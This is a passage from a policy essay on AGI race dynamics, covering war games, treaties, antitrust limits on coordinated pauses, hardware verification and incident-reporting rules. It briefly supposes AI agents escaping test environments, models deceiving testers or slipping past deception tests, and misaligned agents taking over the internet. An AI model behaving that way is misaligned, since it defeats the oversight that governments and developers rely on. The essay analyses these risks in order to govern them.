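*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), instead divides the future into four phases: both the United States and China are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, only one has it, and both have it. This usefully corrects polarity theory, because the reasons to attack change from phase to phase even though the number of great powers stays the same. The phases could be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or in secret. CNAS also doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence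 at an acceptable cost.

### What players do in war games

War games let players, rather than a scenario's author, decide how each side reacts. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions they ran of a game called Intelligence Rising between 2020 and 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play large technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, a team chooses two policies and divides up its AI research, openly or in secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, partly by rolling dice. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

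The four teams usually formed two blocs. The Chinese company and government acted almost as a single team from the start, while American companies often wanted something in return for their help and sometimes deceived their government. Often, more than one team reached the most advanced AI in the final turn. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind used cyberattacks or military force to try to stop the leader. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and seized its chip factories, mainly to get compute. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games.

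No team ever delayed releasing its most advanced AI over safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Many players worked on AI or were training to, and many knew about the dangers.

The facilitators noticed that building up armies and weapons caused less instability than building up cyber power. They suggest this was because teams built their armies in public but could develop cyber weapons in secret. This fits Sarah Kreps's view that uncertainty about a rival's abilities is especially dangerous. Attacks on the leader were more likely when the governments had not already agreed to respect each other's independence.

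These results are better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it would. The people who designed the game also ran it, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games, and they report most patterns with words such as "often" instead of counts. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a 12-player session in Paris that shows how much the facilitator matters. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. That may be realistic, but it was the moderator's judgment rather than a result of anything the Chinese team did.

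The rules also make the game more dangerous as more developers succeed, because each team that completes the most advanced AI must roll separately for its safety, and one failure spoils the ending for everyone. The calculation with repeated draws works the same way. Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried adding teams without strong AI research in early versions, but those teams could do little and rarely changed the outcome. The standard game leaves them out, so it cannot show what would happen with five well-matched powers.

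Players who know that a game is about to end may also take risks that a government would avoid. When Chupilkin told the language models that their game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war.

RAND's exercises examine a single government more closely. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which participants advised an American president. Participants first learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support.

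The participants' advice depended on what they believed about AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it made relations with China less stable. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Nobody played China, so the exercise can't show whether either policy would have worked. But it supports Karl Mueller's warning that beliefs about AI can be as dangerous as AI itself. The programme ran nine scenarios a total of 52 times in a year, but Girven, who writes about it for RAND, says its aim is preparedness, not prediction.

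*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had funded, for a wave of cyberattacks. The ministers could put pressure on the developer, but only by admitting that they had backed a dangerous product. In the second turn, somebody released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, which left the ministers with no company to pressure. One finding was that the officials had difficulty agreeing on when a wave of attacks becomes a national crisis. The loss of control was not a finding, because the organisers wrote it into the scenario. More sovereign AI would put more governments in the awkward position of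 regulating a company they had funded.

### The same questions for four arrangements

The table below compares one leader, two rivals, several powers (about five states with similar AI) and open diffusion, in which anyone can download an AI model nearly as good as the best. An outside attack comes from a state or group that builds no frontier AI. "Evidence" means measurements or real events, "model" means a formal model, and "judgement" covers expert opinion, scenarios, war games and inferences from theory.

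Visibility is one of the few factors that have been measured, and the measurements show that much remains hidden. Epoch AI's highest estimate for chips smuggled into China is more than five times its lowest. Nobody can see who is running an open model or why, although anyone can test it.

The rows are not equally important, so the arrangement with the most reassuring entries may not be the safest. A small increase in the chance of nuclear war could outweigh a large fall in the number of accidents.

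| | One leader | Two rivals | Several powers | Open diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to strike first | High for rivals until the lead is secure (model) | High if either expects the other to pull far ahead (model) | Less to fear from any one rival, but more pairs (judgement) | Low, since destroying one project gains little (judgement) |
| Incentive to race | Low while the lead is large (model) | High, though mutual restraint can hold (model) | Higher still if they are closely matched (model) | Low only if developers publish everything at once (model) |
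| Visibility of capability | Few sites to watch, but no equal to check them (judgement) | Partial: rough chip counts, hidden private models (evidence) | Lower, with more programmes to watch (judgement) | High for the models, low for their users (evidence) |
| Risk of accident | Fewest projects, but no equal to contain a failure (model) | Higher if the two race (model) | Higher still without common rules (model) | High, since nobody can recall a faulty model (judgement) |
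| Chance of outside attack | High if nuclear powers without frontier AI fear conquest (judgement) | Still high from a nuclear power left behind, such as Russia (judgement) | Lower if the main nuclear powers are included (judgement) | Lower from states (judgement), but hackers gain ability (evidence) |

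## Whether few or many developers can agree on limits and standards

Common rules would make most of these arrangements safer, because developers bound by the same limits would have less reason to rush and rivals would have less to fear. The number of developers affects how likely an agreement is and what it contains.

If an agreement needs every developer, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of joining, two developers will both join 81 percent of the time, but ten will all join only 35 percent of the time. If each member then has a 3 percent chance of breaking the agreement in any year, it has a 74 percent chance of lasting five years with two members and a 22 percent chance with ten. A larger group also has more sites to inspect, and each member can hold out for better terms because the others can't go ahead without it.

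These sums probably understate the chance that a large group will agree. Decisions to join are rarely independent, since governments and firms often sign because others have. An agreement may also work without everyone. If any eight of the ten were enough, the chance would rise to 93 percent, higher than for two developers who must both join. Eight members would be enough for a rule on reporting accidents, but not for a cap on the most powerful models, because one capable developer outside the cap could restart the race.

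Treaties with many members often begin as agreements among a few. Almost every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the United States and the Soviet Union settled most of its text between themselves. Declarations on AI that many governments negotiated have been vaguer. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, compares the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which had 28 signatories and focused on safety, with the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, which stresses "industry-led voluntary measures". The later wording suits the Trump administration, whose delegation promoted the rejection of global governance at the New Delhi summit, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The number of governments involved doesn't explain the change, since one powerful government can weaken a text as much as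 many small ones can.

### What a few holders would leave out

A small group of developers can agree more easily but may not want to bind itself. A lone leader has nobody to bargain with and can drop a self-imposed limit whenever it becomes inconvenient. Two leaders have more reason to restrain each other, but may find it easier to agree on limits for everyone else.

The nuclear precedent is discouraging for outsiders. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers agreed to negotiate towards disarmament, and more than fifty years later all five still have nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a treaty to ban the weapons, and no nuclear power took part. Middle powers that viewed a cap on AI the same way could refuse to admit inspectors, or could host developers who wanted to avoid the rules.

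Companies face the same objection at home. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Dario Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf also notes that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow.

### How governments could lose the option to restrain AI

Governments that don't want to restrain AI today may want to later. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what could make them unable to do so. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where some researchers have drafted a treaty to halt advanced AI. The analysis also applies to milder limits, because a government that wants to slow or steer training has to know who is training what.

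Barnett assumes a system in which governments forbid training runs above a certain size, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and restrict research that would make the size limit easy to evade. The system works only while dangerous models take a lot of hardware to train. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run, so once somebody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors have to watch very small clusters too. The developer also could not prove that it had deleted every copy, because the weights of even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

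Barnett lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder and estimates how far governments could reverse each one. The list includes two forms of wider distribution, both of which Barnett considers difficult to reverse. If sales and smuggling spread chips among many owners, governments may never find enough of them. If more countries build AI, or fewer follow either the United States or China, a deal between those two would no longer be enough, because there would be "more individual actors to appease".

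Barnett considers five developments almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in algorithms, new ways of building AI, and the training, release or escape of a catastrophically dangerous model. A single developer could cause any of them. Having few developers may make them less likely, but it would not protect governments from carelessness by those few.

Progress in algorithms also limits how long any cap on compute can work. The compute needed for a given ability falls each year by an estimated factor of 3 to 60. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. A cluster of 100 could train it in the same time a little over six years from now at the slow rate, or about 20 months from now at the fast rate.

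Barnett recommends keeping chip manufacturing in few places, fitting new chips with location trackers, and encouraging small customers to rent compute instead of buying chips. This advice would concentrate hardware more than developers, since dozens of companies could train models in the same handful of monitored data centres. But it conflicts with sovereign AI. A middle power that rents chips located abroad can lose access to them as quickly as it lost access to Mythos, so it would want firm guarantees of access before it gave up on owning data centres.

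Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and therefore wants governments to act early. Tracking chips costs far less than a halt, so the advice is reasonable even for governments that doubt they will ever want one.

### Weapons that look like ordinary products

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are more pessimistic about limits on AI itself. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is used throughout the economy. A nuclear inspector can visit a power station and check the uranium without learning much about the country's tanks or aircraft. But the same AI model can plan deliveries for a supermarket and for an army. To tell which it was doing, an inspector would have to examine the algorithms, the training data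 and how each organisation used them, which would reveal military and commercial secrets. Governments therefore refuse such inspections, and without inspections they don't trust each other's promises.

Vaynman and Volpe would rather have governments agree to keep weapons that use AI recognisable. In their example from rocketry, the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way in the early 1960s. By the 1970s, the missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while the space rockets stayed above ground and burned liquid fuel. Military planners made the change so that the missiles would survive an attack, but it also made them easy to recognise. AI could make weapons harder to recognise. For example, a self-steering cargo ship fitted with missile launchers would have no crew quarters to identify it as a warship.

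Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", a small group of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members would put a cryptographic marker in every military AI system, run these systems on distinct hardware and make their decisions traceable enough to audit. They would sell military AI only to countries that accepted the same rules, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does with nuclear technology. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that one power could impose such rules, because Chinese firms such as DeepSeek built competitive models despite American export controls. They also consider a pact between two governments too narrow, since other states and private companies have important capabilities.

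Companies might join an agreement on AI standards for commercial reasons. Shops pay more for certified timber, and some refuse to stock any other kind. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Diamond traders benefit from customs checks in 86 countries that they could not organise themselves. Defence ministries could create similar incentives by buying only certified AI.

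Although the marker can show that a marked system is military, it cannot show that an unmarked one is civilian. A government that wanted to hide a weapon would leave the marker off, and finding the weapon would require the same inspections that governments refuse. The cartel would probably be better at controlling exports than at controlling secret domestic programmes. Vaynman and Volpe also accept that the cartel can work only if cheating brings a small and short-lived advantage. If the first state to build AGI could disarm its rivals, no state could safely trust the others.

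Those outside an agreement would have less reason to cooperate than its members. The Nuclear Suppliers Group kept sensitive technology from India until 2008, but India still tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

Vaynman and Volpe think AI lacks the choke points that helped control other technologies, while Barnett calls the concentrated chip supply "a governance asset". The evidence of 2026 supports Barnett on chips and Vaynman and Volpe on models. Governments can still restrict chips because Huawei makes a small fraction of the AI compute that Nvidia does. They have had much less success restricting models, which Chinese developers keep publishing a few months after the American ones.

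### The calls to slow down, and the lawsuit

A cartel that included companies would also need a legal basis, because American antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to limit competition. In June 2026, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it.

Pressure for an agreement grew over the summer. In late July, employees of the leading laboratories asked Washington to help build a plan for a slowdown, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. The article also describes the AI build-out as the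 most expensive infrastructure bet in history. Any company that slowed down alone would risk its share of that bet.

On 12 September Amodei published a three-step plan in which each step involves more parties than the last. First, every frontier company would admit outside evaluators. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, because that step needed no one else's consent. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded in agreement the same day.

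Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued the companies in a federal court in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that the four rivals illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, making subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that leaving safety to private agreements between powerful companies could itself cause humans to lose control of AI.

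The plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement, and several chief executives praising an essay may not count as one. If they do show it, good intentions would be a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, and held that Congress, not a profession, decides when competition is too dangerous.

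Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that set the pace for every company would remove most of the difficulty, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. But President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

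Companies can agree on limits more easily when there are few of them, but the agreement is also harder to defend against an antitrust challenge. If four firms dominate a market, they can slow it down together, which would help safety but could look like collusion to a judge. A single national project would have no competitors to collude with, but it would create the concentration of power that Hadshar and Davidson fear.

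### One page at the White House

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called it "morally binding", while Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it voluntary. Amodei said it was only "a start", and the White House adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

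The accord shows that six companies under one government can agree quickly, but they may agree on little. Basu sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing, which is almost the opposite of limiting the pace of development. No Chinese or European developer signed it. By late November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released stronger models. These releases don't prove that their leaders were insincere in September, because they had offered to slow down together and still had no agreement to do so.

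The six companies in the accord have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Auditors could at least tell each company whether its rivals were keeping their promises, which firms need to know in order to slow down together. In November Amodei asked Congress to make risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators compulsory.

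### What a chip could prove, and to whom

Agreements between hostile governments need evidence that doesn't depend on trusting anyone's auditors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that AI has no comparable test. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks can't yet reach conclusions that all experts would accept.

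Measuring the hardware might be possible sooner. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a second processor to each AI chip and sealing both in an enclosure that disables them if anyone tampers with it. The extra processor would produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. For example, it might show that the chip had not been used in a training run above an agreed size, or that a developer had run the required safety tests, though it could not show that a model that passed them was harmless. It would reveal much less than a code inspection, which could help with the dead zone.

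Each government would have to trust that nobody had hidden a back door in the device. One solution is for rival blocs to each make a processor, and for the chip to work only when the processors give the same answer. A back door in the American processor would then fail because the Chinese processor would give a different answer, and vice versa. Aarne and Petrie think this would be most feasible with a small number of blocs, "ideally two". Other countries could rely on the same chips if they believed the two blocs would not collude.

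Giving each chip a separate security system from every bloc becomes less attractive as the number of blocs grows. If each system costs 5 percent of the price of the chip, two cost 10 percent, which Aarne and Petrie consider bearable, but ten would cost 50 percent. The chip also locks if the systems disagree, so each added bloc could shut down everyone's hardware by building a processor that gave wrong answers. Ten blocs would do better to design one device together and explain every choice to each other, which takes longer but doesn't require a separate system for each bloc.

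Factories would need supervision as well. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one in every thousand finished devices. If a cheat slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, but with only ten altered chips the chance would fall to 1 percent. Sampling would therefore help against someone who wants to train a large model in secret, but it would be unlikely to catch someone who needs only a few chips to copy or alter an existing model. It also would not cover the millions of AI chips already in use without the device, which governments would have to register or retire.

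Barnett warns that today's monitoring methods must get past the prototype stage and withstand attacks by states. In the meantime, governments could use a cruder check, disconnecting their chips and letting rivals confirm that the chips have no power. Any number of inspectors could understand that evidence, but nobody could use the chips while they were disconnected.

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal arms control and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of limits. Sharing test results and warnings about accidents would be a natural first step.

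### Different rules for the same models

Governments can share warnings only after they receive them. The main sets of rules differ in what developers must test and how soon they must report an accident.

| | Testing | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Voluntary government review of frontier models | Voluntary |
| California | Large developers publish their safety plans and summaries of their risk assessments | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
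| European Union | Developers of the most capable general models must test them, including with simulated attacks | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| China | Public services must pass a security assessment before launch, largely about forbidden content | Within hours for serious cyber incidents |

The European deadlines come from a code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act itself requires reports "without undue delay". The Chinese deadlines come from general rules on network security, so an AI system that deceived its testers without disrupting a network might not be covered.

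The American federal framework is the hardest for foreigners to match, because nobody outside the process could read it until at least September. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies, asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework, which is voluntary and underlies an executive order of 2 June. Allied countries can't align their tests with a confidential standard, and a rival can't judge whether the American tests are strict.

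All these rules largely exclude the systems most relevant to war. The EU's AI Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and China's rules for generative AI cover services offered to the public. A company that has to report when its chatbot harms a customer might therefore not have to report when the same model misidentifies a target in military use.

An international network of AI safety institutes was meant to align testing methods. It began in November 2024 with ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members have run joint tests, and in December 2025 they replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science". The network can't require a developer to hand over a model or a government to pass on a warning.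 Its members get more done in smaller groups, as when the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together.

The clearest danger of this patchwork is that warnings may not be shared. Suppose a Chinese developer discovers that its agents can escape from a widely used type of test environment. It tells the Chinese government within hours, but no rule requires the government to tell anyone else, so an American laboratory might have the same accident a month later with a stronger model. The hotline that the United States and China are setting up could help those two governments, but Canada or Japan would still depend on one of them to pass on the warning.

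Allies especially need such warnings because they connect their systems. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American project, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, meant to link the sensors and commanders of the United States and its partners. If a French system began to mistake decoys for aircraft, it could pass the error to everyone on the network. If the warning came in a format that only French engineers understood, the other allies would learn of the problem too late.

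Uniform rules can also lead every government to miss the same problem. Suppose a test fails to detect a certain kind of deception 20 percent of the time. If every government uses that test, one deceptive model in five passes everywhere. If three governments use independent tests with the same failure rate, about one in 125 passes all three. Developers also learn to do well on a test they know, so a single worldwide standard would gradually measure preparation for the test more than safety.

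Governments could agree on what developers must report, how soon and in what form, while each kept designing its own tests. Such an agreement would not require a cap on AI or inspections, and it would be useful even if several countries stayed out. Intelligence agencies might be the main obstacle, since an agency that hopes to exploit a flaw in a rival's AI has a reason to keep its government from reporting the flaw.
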